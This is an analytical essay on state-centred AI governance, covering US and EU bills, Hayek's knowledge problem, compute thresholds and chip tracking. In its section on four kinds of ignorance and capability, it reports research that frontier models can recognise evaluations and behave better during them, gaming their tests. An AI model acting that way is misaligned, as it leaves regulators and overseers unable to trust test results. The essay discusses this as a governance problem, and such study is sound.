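# Can the State Know and Steer AI Development? The Assumptions of State-Centred Governance and How They Fail

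## What state-centred governance of AI assumes

In state-centred governance of artificial intelligence, public authorities decide which AI systems developers may build or release, whether through rules, licences, funding or ownership. Most of the debate about it concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance*, call governance centralised when a few bodies, typically central agencies, hold the power to govern AI, and decentralised when local governments, companies and research institutions share that power. They observe that most states do some of both. In the United States, the balance between the two became a political issue in 2026. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, counted some 370 AI-related measures before state legislatures by June.

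### From disclosure to ownership

In its milder forms, state governance only requires developers to disclose what they are doing. California's SB 53, in force since 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also covers transparency reports, reports of critical safety incidents and whistleblower protection. The law calls for a public computing cluster as well, which is a small example of directed funding.

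Mandatory testing goes further. Two proposals before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. A third, the MONITOR Act, would create a licensing system under which no advanced model could be sold or released for public use without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice of de facto licensing, in which no statute requires permission but companies cannot in practice release a model without it. The Ban Superintelligence Act would impose controls earlier, at the development stage. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit system under a new Department of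 Artificial Intelligence, which could itself define "advanced" AI and would have complete access to a laboratory's digital and physical infrastructure.

The state can also seek control through ownership. The US government already holds 10% of the chipmaker Intel (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership …*). A June 2026 bill would take 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies and have a seven-member commission use the voting shares to block company decisions that hurt the public and push for ones that help (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the state should take over the companies altogether.

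The state has to know more as its powers grow. A disclosure law requires developers to describe their models, while a licensing law also requires officials to judge whether a description is true and whether the model is safe enough. The seven commissioners in the Sanders bill would have to tell a harmful business decision from a useful one while the company was still considering it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that even disclosure works only if an agency has the expertise to pick out the relevant information and verify it. Opinion on licensing is divided. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation, found it particularly promising for frontier AI. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the work by Guha and colleagues, argues that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards,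 which would take months or years to establish, and that it may entrench a handful of rich companies.

### The case for state action

The oldest reason for wanting state governance is that some harms fall on outsiders. If a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the patients and the hospital suffer most of the harm, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of this harm, but only after it has happened and only up to what the company can afford.

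Competition can lead AI developers to cut safety tests even if they would all prefer that everyone tested properly, because a developer that spends three extra months on testing gives its rivals a three-month lead. A binding rule reduces this pressure because it applies to the rivals too. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, describes companies shrinking or sidelining safety teams to bring products to market.

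Safety is also partly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. A reliable method for testing models would protect every developer's customers, even if the developer contributed nothing to the research, so markets will tend to supply too little of this research. The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, lists the undersupply of public goods among the drawbacks of leaving development to profit-seeking companies.

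People on different sides of the debate support some public role in AI. Cappelletti and Kim report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told Senator Sanders he too wanted the public to hold equity in AI companies, though not 50%, and that President Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with the public. Koonin doubts that governments can restrain frontier development, but grants that the public has good reason for concern because the work is concentrated in a few companies and the models are opaque even to their builders.

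Adam Thierer is less convinced. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he treats the present calls as part of a recurring pattern in which every major technological revolution eventually brings demands that the state centrally manage or own the new technology. That history does not settle whether the demands are right this time. A better objection is that the three arguments above establish that private decisions about AI will sometimes go wrong, but not that a government would decide better. That depends on what the government can find out, what it can do and what it wants.

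### Knowing, steering and wanting

State-centred governance of AI mainly assumes that the state can identify what developers are building and that it can steer AI development. Steering means changing which AI developers build, how fast, or with what safeguards, in a direction chosen in advance. A government that accidentally delays a model or drives a laboratory abroad affects AI development without steering it.

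Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, challenges the assumption of identification. The US Defense Department paid for the early internet and federal agencies defined its protocols, so the state knew the technology from the inside. By contrast, private companies built today's large models with private capital, and the Stanford AI Index counts nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 as coming from industry. This creates an information asymmetry, because companies know important things that regulators do not. Kim adds that the companies' own knowledge is incomplete, since they find out what a model can do by scaling it up and observing it. Even with perfect disclosure, a regulator would therefore know only as much as the company does.

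Koonin distinguishes steering how AI is used from steering how it is developed. He thinks rules on how a hospital or a bank uses AI are feasible and already under way. He is more doubtful about rules on which capabilities may exist, because dozens of countries pursue frontier research and no single government can bind them all. This is a strong argument against a national law that promises to stop a capability from appearing anywhere, but a weaker one against a law that aims only to change what companies within its reach do.

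A third assumption, often unstated, is that the state wants the right ends. The case for state action starts from the fact that companies follow their own interests, but it can overlook that officials have interests too. Governments have elections to win and foreign rivals to watch. According to Just Security, most states worry more about regulating too much than too little, because they fear that innovation will move elsewhere. There may also be no single right end. Guha and colleagues stress that safety, privacy, accuracy and freedom from bias conflict with one another, so a regulator that wants all of them must still choose.

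To steer AI development, a government needs state capacity, the ability to carry out what it has decided. This depends on information, skilled staff, money and legal power. Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, compares elected leaders to people steering a ship whose rudder has come loose from the helm, because they pass laws and only part of what they intended happens. Counting laws can therefore overstate capacity. Sun and Chen, comparing eight states, measured the central authority's capacity by the number of national AI strategies and laws in force in December 2024. A country with many statutes and no inspectors would score well on that measure.

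### The chain of conditions

Put together, these assumptions form a chain. For a state to prevent a particular harm from a particular AI system, five things have to go right:

1. Detect: officials learn that a developer is building or using the system.
2. Understand: they find out what it can do and how the developer is using it.
3. Choose: they pick a response that would actually reduce the harm.
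4. Act: they have the legal power, people and money to carry the response through, and the developer complies.
5. Act in time: they do all this before the harm occurs or becomes irreversible.

Motive affects every link in the chain: how hard officials look, what they count as a danger, whom their remedy favours, whether they enforce it and how long they wait.

The choice of what to regulate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an agency could detect every model, understand each one and still regulate the wrong thing. Guha and colleagues use the example of the fear that language models will help people make biological weapons. Someone who wants a pathogen also needs a laboratory and raw materials, so a rule on laboratories or suppliers might prevent more harm than a rule on models.

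Some arithmetic shows why the number of links matters. Suppose each of the five holds with probability 0.8, and suppose they are independent, so that success at one leaves the odds of the others unchanged. The probability that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one chance in three. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and 0.8 is purely an illustration. But to bring the whole chain back up to 0.8, each link would have to hold about 96% of the time, which is a lot to ask of any public agency.

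It is doubtful, though, that the five links are independent. If each still has a 0.8 chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how much their failures overlap. It is 0.8 if the links always fail in the same cases. If they always fail in different cases, the chance is 0, because the five 20% failure rates add up to 100% and one link fails in every case.

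Some failures will occur together, most likely because agencies are short of staff. An agency without engineers will miss systems, misread the ones it finds and write poor rules for them. Suppose half of all agencies have good staff and manage each of the five links with probability 0.95, while the other half manage each with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all five links hold rises from 0.33 to about 0.44. Only the well-staffed agencies do better than before. The chain holds about 77% of the time for them and about 12% of the time for the others.

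An agency that studies a model for longer will understand it better but act later. Pahlka cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that federal rulemaking with public notice and comment takes four years on average, long enough for several generations of models to appear at the current pace.

A strong link can also make up for a weak one. If the law makes the developer prove that a system is safe, officials who are not convinced can block it without having to discover the danger themselves. Kim notes that governments did something like this with genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when they settled who had to demonstrate safety before deployment. However, doubtful officials will also hold back harmless products. Duplicating a link helps too. If whistleblowers expose 80% of the systems that inspectors miss, the detection rate rises from 0.8 to 0.96, but the chance that the whole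 chain works rises only to 0.39, assuming the other links are independent and unchanged.

This chain oversimplifies how governments work, but it is still useful as a checklist, at least for harms that leave no chance to try again. *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black, 2002) identifies a linear progression from policy to implementation as one of the assumptions behind "command and control", the model in which governments give orders and others follow them. In practice, regulators and companies respond to each other, and officials can learn from a failed rule.

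### Failures of information, capacity and motive

Black also lists critics' objections to command and control: unsuitable instruments, insufficient knowledge, inadequate implementation, and poor motivation among both the regulated and the regulators. For AI, most of these are failures of information, capacity or motive. An information failure occurs when the state does not know what it needs to know. In Koonin's example, an outsider cannot tell whether rented computers are training a large model or running a weather forecast. A capacity failure occurs when the state knows enough but cannot carry out its decision. In 2017 a security researcher named Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, applied for a job there, and failed the first screening because the personnel office could not match his résumé to the job description. He got the job after senior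 officials intervened several times. A motive failure occurs when those in charge could act well but prefer not to. One example is regulatory capture, the bending of regulation towards the interests of an industry or part of it. It would be capture if a regulator wrote rules to suit the largest AI companies, which according to Just Security hope that friendly regulation will raise their competitors' costs.

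These failures are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. The personnel office in Cable's case already had all the facts, so more disclosure would have changed nothing. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and talent in AI governance, warns that gaps in tools and expertise could even make regulation counterproductive. Hiring engineers would address those gaps, but it would not correct a government's bad aims and would make that government better at pursuing them.

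### The price of central control

The Collective Intelligence Project describes the most severe form of the state-centred model, which it calls "authoritarian technocracy". It argues that societies facing a transformative technology tend to see a three-way trade-off between progress (more advanced capabilities), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety. "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety, "shared stagnation" gives up progress, and authoritarian technocracy gives up participation. This last camp entrusts advanced technology to a few companies or states, on the view that public involvement is too slow, too dangerous or too likely to produce bad decisions, and that control must become more severe as the world grows more dangerous. The project's examples are the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which it reads as advocating total global surveillance against catastrophic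 technologies, and China's response to Covid.

It identifies one real advantage of this path, which is that a central authority may find it easier to avoid a known risk or coordinate a response to a pandemic. The disadvantages it lists are a loss of legitimacy (as in the protests against China's zero-Covid policy), the injustice of autocracy, and the failures of central planning.

The label fits some proposals much better than others. A Californian law that makes companies publish their safety plans does not reduce public participation. Sanders presents public ownership as a way to increase it, although citizens would act only through seven people nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The trade-off also concedes too much to the technocrat, because it assumes that a society which gives up participation gets safety in return, and that happens only if the chain holds. A government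 that cannot detect or understand what it controls may take away the public's say without reducing the danger. One of the drawbacks the project lists is a reason to expect this. Central planners struggle to gather the information their decisions require, an objection the economist Friedrich Hayek raised against economic planning.

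## Why a central authority may not know enough

Hayek's objection to central planning concerns knowledge, so it applies even to a government of honest and clever people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) considers whether one authority should plan a whole economy or many people should each plan their own part. He starts from the premise that useful knowledge is dispersed. Each person holds scraps of it, which often contradict other people's, and nobody holds the whole.

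Much of this knowledge is also local. Hayek mentions a shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty cargo steamers, and an estate agent who deals almost entirely in temporary opportunities. Both know what is available that day and where, though neither knows any science that a ministry lacks. Hayek's next premise is that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. A report to the capital may therefore be out of date when it arrives. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge either, because compiling them means grouping things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may matter most to the decision.

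Hayek concludes that the "man on the spot" should make decisions. That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

A lecture that Hayek gave in 1968, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), adds the premise that some facts come to light only through competition. Nobody would hold a race if everyone knew the winner beforehand. If a planner replaces the competition, nobody discovers these facts, so even a better survey could not collect them. Hayek accepts that, because the facts are unknown in advance, nobody can measure how many of them competition found, so the evidence for his view comes from comparing whole societies.

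These premises fit some parts of AI better than others. Knowledge of how people use AI is as scattered as anything in Hayek's examples, but only a handful of companies know how to train a frontier model. Knowledge of a model's abilities is also much less local than knowledge of spare room on a steamer, because copies of a model are identical and a flaw found in one is in all of them. This makes it closer to scientific knowledge, where Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may know best, though that leaves the problem of choosing them.

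### Skills and forests

In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) points out that people know things they cannot put into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how. A medical student who has memorised the symptoms in a textbook must still learn at the bedside to recognise the disease. Polanyi thought research depends on such tacit knowledge too. As the London Review of Books' *An Example of the Good Life* summarises his view, a scientist cannot adequately describe how to do science.

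The same is probably true of AI research. An experienced engineer may sense that a training run is going wrong before being able to say why, while an official who receives the same logs may not notice a problem. But Polanyi also says that people learn this kind of skill by practising it under a teacher. A government can therefore obtain some of it by hiring people who have trained models or by placing its own staff beside them, but not by asking for more documents.

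In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described what can happen when officials change something to make it more legible, meaning easier for officials who take no part in it to see, count and compare. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters who wanted a steady revenue from timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of same-aged trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. The trees were easy to count and the first crop did well, but later crops grew poorly because the foresters had cleared away much of the plant and animal life that kept the soil fertile.

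Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is similarly easy to count. That is one attraction of compute thresholds, which impose legal duties above a set amount. But a company trying to stay below the threshold can look for ways to make its model more capable that don't add to the counted compute. Scott's case is a better warning against redesigning an activity around a number than against collecting the number, since counting the trees did little harm until the foresters started planting to suit the count.

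### Four kinds of ignorance

Officials can be ignorant about AI in at least four ways, and making companies talk is a full remedy for only one of them.

The simplest reason is information asymmetry. A company knows how much compute it used, what its own tests found and how its staff use a model before release, and a central authority may not. Disclosure can fix this, at least for information that people can write down. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American criminal courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, but the company that sells it keeps the method a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it, with written warnings, although the court could not verify how it worked. A law forcing the company to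 open its method to auditors would have solved that problem. A company with something to hide may still disclose selectively, which is a common problem in regulation.

As Kim observed, even the developer does not know some things. Before a large training run, it can disclose only a forecast, though that is still useful. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) cites research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to inputs such as its size and training compute, as a rough guide to systems that nobody has built yet. These laws predict overall performance better than they predict a particular ability, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software.

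Hayek's remedy works less well for AI development. He wanted to leave decisions with the people who have the relevant knowledge, but before a training run the company can guess the result only somewhat better than the regulator can. Only his point about discovery still applies, because companies will learn the result by trying. This is a good reason to let them try when a failure would do little harm, but a much weaker one when it could hurt many people who had no part in the trial.

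Some facts become known only after people have used a system. Jeffrey Depp, in *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, a US advocacy group, argues that this is true of AI's most important uses and even of its dangers. Disclosure before release cannot cover these facts, but reporting afterwards can at least help people learn them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, keeps a public database of adverse events involving medical devices. Outside researchers can also find problems. Whittlestone and Clark describe how the Gender Shades research project found in 2018 that computer vision products from IBM, Microsoft and others worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, after which IBM updated its system. The drawback of learning after release is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, a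 problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

Finally, an agency can have all the relevant information and still not understand it. Sometimes there is too much to review. According to Rost, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI-based devices by early 2025. Its reviewers could assess any one of them, but the agency had lost about 15% of its workforce. More staff would help with that, but would help less where there is nothing suitable to measure. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, whereas an AI test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. More troublingly, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80%. Giving the agency such a model's weights, the numbers set by training, would help little, because nobody can yet reliably tell from them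 what the model will do.

Regulators do not always need to understand what they regulate. Zittrain points out in *Intellectual Debt* that the leaflet for the wakefulness drug Provigil describes its mechanism as unknown. Doctors prescribe it anyway because of its observed effects. But test results are weaker evidence about an AI model that can recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug cannot do.

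### Does the problem grow with capability?

Rost argues that disclosure becomes less effective as AI systems advance beyond their overseers' abilities. He compares six oversight arrangements and rates each on six qualities, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct mistakes. For simple AI, he finds that the main obstacle is secrecy, which disclosure removes. At the frontier, he finds models that can game their tests and what he calls "self-referential opacity", in which the body under oversight designs and conducts its own oversight and interprets the results. His example of such opacity is frontier developers' voluntary safety commitments.

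When a company grades its own safety work, no outsider has the standing to disagree. This problem is separate from that of documents nobody can understand, since the company's reports may be perfectly clear.

Rost's ratings support his claim only weakly. One of the six cases, nuclear inspection, serves purely as an analogy. For the other five, in order of how far the AI exceeds its overseers, these are the numbers of qualities that Rost rates as strained or failing:

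| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 3 |
| FDA rules for medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AISI, the British government's body for testing advanced models | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The FDA regulates more complex systems than the courts use and still does best, which Rost attributes to its legal powers and long experience. Without the voluntary commitments, the sequence is 3, 1, 3, 4, and Rost says the two points at its upper end do not make a pattern. He was the only rater, and he accepts that weak institutions could explain the results as well as strong models could. The counts measure strain on institutions, so they are only indirect evidence of whether officials can understand what companies tell them.

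Self-referential opacity seems to have little to do with capability. Rost says that finding it in a low-capability case would count against his view, and his own account of the EU AI Act comes close to describing such a case. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, though many of those systems are far simpler than a frontier model. An inspector with legal powers would provide the missing outside assessment however capable the model was. His point about gamed tests is more convincing, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can tell a test from real use. Whether that problem keeps growing also depends on how quickly testers improve.

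### Planning and prohibiting

Rost notes that even a regulator who understands very little about a system can order its owner to shut it down. This suggests a reply to Hayek, that forbidding a hazard takes less knowledge than planning an industry. Hayek was arguing against directing an entire economy under one plan, which requires comparing every use of every resource. A government that bans a poisonous paint needs to know that the paint poisons people and roughly what its users would lose, but it can leave the search for a replacement to the manufacturers.

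Polanyi made a similar distinction in *The Republic of Science* (1962), an essay that compares the organisation of science to that of a market. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Márta Fehér quotes. He meant this as a warning to people who wanted to plan research, but he also conceded that governments can stop it.

A little algebra shows how much knowledge a ban saves. Suppose that a product is worth *B* to society, that it has a probability *p* of causing a disaster costing *H*, and that a ban would remove the risk completely. Then the ban is worthwhile if

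*p* × *H* > *B*.

The government needs to know only whether the expected harm from a disaster is greater than the benefit of the product. If the disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the product does good, a ban is justified whenever the probability of disaster, *p*, is above 0.1%. Officials who are confident that *p* is at least 1% can act on very rough knowledge. But if reasonable estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, the decision depends on where in that range *p* falls, which nobody knows. Estimates for a new kind of AI model may easily spread that far.

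Lawmakers also have to define what a ban covers. Officials could enforce a ban on every model above a certain compute threshold without knowing much about any particular model, but they would stop many useful ones. A ban on models that could help someone make a pathogen would spare those, but officials would have to find out which models it covered, and tests cannot prove that a model lacks the ability. So a ban reduces what officials need to know mainly by being broad. A broad ban also forgoes whatever the forbidden models would have been good for, and if Hayek is right about discovery, nobody will ever be able to calculate that loss.

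The knowledge problem gets worse as governments move from forbidding things to choosing them. An official who funds one line of research over another, or votes the public's shares in an AI company, has to judge what is worth building, and Hayek's argument is strongest on that question.

### Watching what is already visible

Whittlestone and Clark think governments are ignorant about AI partly because they have not looked. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but when Whittlestone and Clark wrote in 2021, governments had nothing comparable for AI and relied on occasional expert meetings. AI development constantly produces evidence, such as scores on standard tests, published papers, open-source data and products on sale. Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments measure these things repeatedly to detect changes. For example, if tools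 for attacking computers were improving faster than tools for defending them, a government that noticed could try to correct the balance.

They proposed doing much of the core work inside government, partly to build a staff who understand the technology. They predicted that otherwise the information gap would widen, new products would surprise politicians, and hurried, ill-informed laws would follow.

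The proposal is a good answer to the claim that AI is invisible to the state, but it has a large gap. Whittlestone and Clark, who was then at Anthropic, rule out privileged access to corporate information, so officials would see only what an ordinary customer could. They would not see unpublished methods, training runs in progress or models that companies use only internally. Hayek's complaint about statistics also applies, because a model with a mediocre average score may be excellent at one dangerous task, and officials who watched only the average would miss it.

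### Whether AI changes the argument

AI itself might weaken Hayek's argument by gathering and processing knowledge that used to stay scattered among millions of people, which would leave a central authority less ignorant. The hope of planning without markets predates Hayek's 1945 paper. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had already argued that a planner could set prices and adjust them by trial and error until supply matched demand.

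The Streetwise Professor blog post *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a scathing reply to Martin Sandbu of the Financial Times, objects that much of the information a planner needs is local or tacit. Such information may never become data that a computer could use. The Montreal Economic Institute's *Markets and Machines* goes further, arguing that the knowledge in a price does not exist until people bargain and trade. On that view, a planner who abolished the market would have only old prices to work with, however good the computer.

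This is a strong reply to anyone who wants AI to replace markets. It matters less to a safety regulator, who does not need to know what anything should cost. AI could plausibly help a regulator read large amounts of material, such as the files on 1,250 medical devices. It could help less with predicting the outcome of a training run that has not happened. The companies also have AI tools, probably better ones, so the gap between them and the regulator might not close. Officials who used one model to check another would also need a reason to trust the model doing the checking.

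### Can government regulate AI at all?

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, a 2026 article that Depp also wrote, concludes that government cannot regulate AI effectively. Its first reason is that officials cannot know what AI should become. Its second, drawn from public choice economics (the study of officials' own incentives), is that even if they did know, politics would turn limited oversight into expansive control. The Committee for Justice's summary of Depp's article is milder, describing a plea for humility and flexible rules and saying that Depp does not want a regulatory vacuum.

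Depp is right about planning. A commission that decided which capabilities companies should develop over the next ten years would very likely choose badly, and nobody would find out what it had missed. But a regulator can require reports of accidents, or block a model that has helped testers break into a hospital's network, without knowing what AI should become. The argument shows that some kinds of regulation are beyond any government, but not that all of them are.

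*Artificial Regulation* (2025), a research paper that also starts from the knowledge problem, reaches a less sweeping conclusion. It accepts that regulation can correct market failures, but argues that regulators cannot be sure when it will, so they rely on rules of thumb and end up regulating too much in some places and too little in others. If ignorance leads to errors in both directions, that is a stronger reason to make rules easy to reverse than to have no rules.

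Depp recommends market discipline instead of regulation, since AI companies already have to satisfy their customers and protect their reputations. This should work reasonably well when the customer is harmed. For example, a law firm can drop an AI product that invents court cases. Outsiders, such as a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help, cannot respond this way because they are not customers. In Hayek's example, manufacturers used less tin because its price rose, but the price of a model does not automatically rise with the damage it does to outsiders.

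Thierer also draws on Hayek in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (2026). He applies the phrase "pretence of knowledge", from Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture, to AI and asks whose values would guide a state that tried to align AI with human goals. The question is fair, but it applies to companies too, because a developer that trains one model for millions of people is deciding centrally how it will behave. Hayek called monopoly, in which organised industries do the planning, a halfway house between central planning and competition that few people like when they see it. Because there are so few frontier developers, leaving AI to the companies is not quite the decentralised planning he defended.

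## Finding developers through chips and computing power

Frontier developers are easier for a government to find because there are few of them and because of the equipment they need. Training one frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's computing, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A few factories make nearly all the best AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which, along with their power lines, are harder for a company to hide than an algorithm.

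Outsiders with no legal powers can count much of this hardware. *Our latest work*, a page of summaries from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026. It also puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. A government that can demand sales records should be able to get better figures.

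Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and wants governments to keep the option of halting development. He argues that slowing or steering development requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it. That is true if the government wants to be nearly certain that nobody is cheating. A law that relies on lawsuits or on companies' own reports needs much less monitoring, as Barnett accepts.

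### From chip sale to legal duty

Officials can trace chips from their sale to a data centre, then link them to a training run and finally to a legal duty. With each step, they rely more on what the developer tells them.

Factory output and company accounts show how many chips exist and who first bought them. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Some older chips may be in military data centres, which governments will not want foreigners to inspect.

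A large data centre is visible from outside, and the number of chips in it limits how much it can compute. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a data centre with 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. But the same computing power could be used to train one large model, train fifty small ones or answer customers' questions.

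Telling these activities apart is the weakest step, as in Koonin's example of rented computers that may be running a weather forecast. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a chip's location and verifying what it is computing as problems that still need technical research. It also warns that monitoring built into the hardware could be used to spy on people doing legitimate work. Barnett says that if rival states did not trust such monitoring, they might have to either open every workload to inspection or switch the chips off and lose the benefits of the AI systems already running on them.

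The legal duty usually depends on training compute, which is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations while the model makes a prediction and about four more while the computer works out how to correct it. A model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs

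6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about 52 days' work for 10,000 H100s. That is above the 10²⁵ line that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ line in US state laws such as California's SB 53.

In the EU, the developer makes this calculation. The European Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It has had the power to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026.

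It is difficult for outsiders to check the figure. Epoch AI keeps a list, running to mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ operations, and names 22 more that it could not rule out. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the model in the example, an error of that size would give 0.8 × 10²⁵ or 4 × 10²⁵, so an outsider could not be sure whether the model was above the EU's threshold.

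Even an honest developer may be unsure which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the compute a company uses to generate artificial training data, or the part of a run that it has to repeat after a crash. They also cite industry estimates that post-training, which refines a model after it has learned to predict text, takes 10% to 20% of the total. If a model uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations before post-training, and post-training takes 15% of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁵. The model then crosses the EU's line only if post-training counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers can answer these questions, but training methods keep changing, different states may answer differently, and a company close to the line has a reason to prefer the answer that keeps it below.

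### How a threshold decays

As companies spend more and chips improve, a fixed threshold catches more models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) reported that no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI believes xAI's Grok-3 became the first that same month. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's lower threshold. These figures cover only publicly known models.

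Regulators then have to either examine more and more models that are no longer exceptional or raise the threshold. An internal Commission note listed a review of the EU threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens more models were about to cross the threshold.

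A fixed threshold also misses more dangerous models over time, because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, the number of years it takes to fall to a tenth is

*t* = log 10 / log *r*.

Barnett gives a range for *r* of 3 to 60. The compute needed for a capability falls to a tenth after about 2.1 years if *r* is 3, and after about 7 months if it is 60. After that drop, a capability that needs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations today would be well below California's threshold and roughly at the EU's.

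The range is wide because researchers measure different things. Barnett draws it from work by Ho and colleagues and by Scher. The low figure is based on the compute language models need to predict text equally well, which has halved roughly every eight months. The high figure is based on the compute later models needed to match an earlier model's scores on tests of ability. This reduction is larger because developers who are catching up can use better data, train for the skills the tests measure and learn from a stronger model's answers.

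A single new method can also improve efficiency by far more than the average. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who likened the gain from letting a model reason before it answers to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Whether this gain counts as algorithmic progress depends partly on how the term is defined, since the model does more computing each time someone uses it.

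The high rate probably cannot last. Three years of it would cut the compute needed by a factor of 216,000, and a single H100 could then complete a training run that once needed 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. If progress went so far that one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably no longer work. But even at the low rate, a compute threshold that was right when lawmakers set it will be 27 times too high three years later.

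Regulators cannot solve both problems by moving the threshold. If they raise it, they exclude more ordinary models but also miss more efficient ones, and if they lower it, the reverse happens. This is why the paper on legal loopholes treats the threshold as a way to select models for closer study, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls compute most useful as an initial metric. For this kind of screening, setting the threshold too high is worse than setting it too low, because nobody will examine the dangerous models below it, whereas testers can clear the harmless models above it and waste only staff time.

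### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

A threshold is of little use if officials do not know where the chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia long maintained that nobody was smuggling its best ones there. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said that the company obeyed the export rules but could not control what happened with "our customers' customers' customer".

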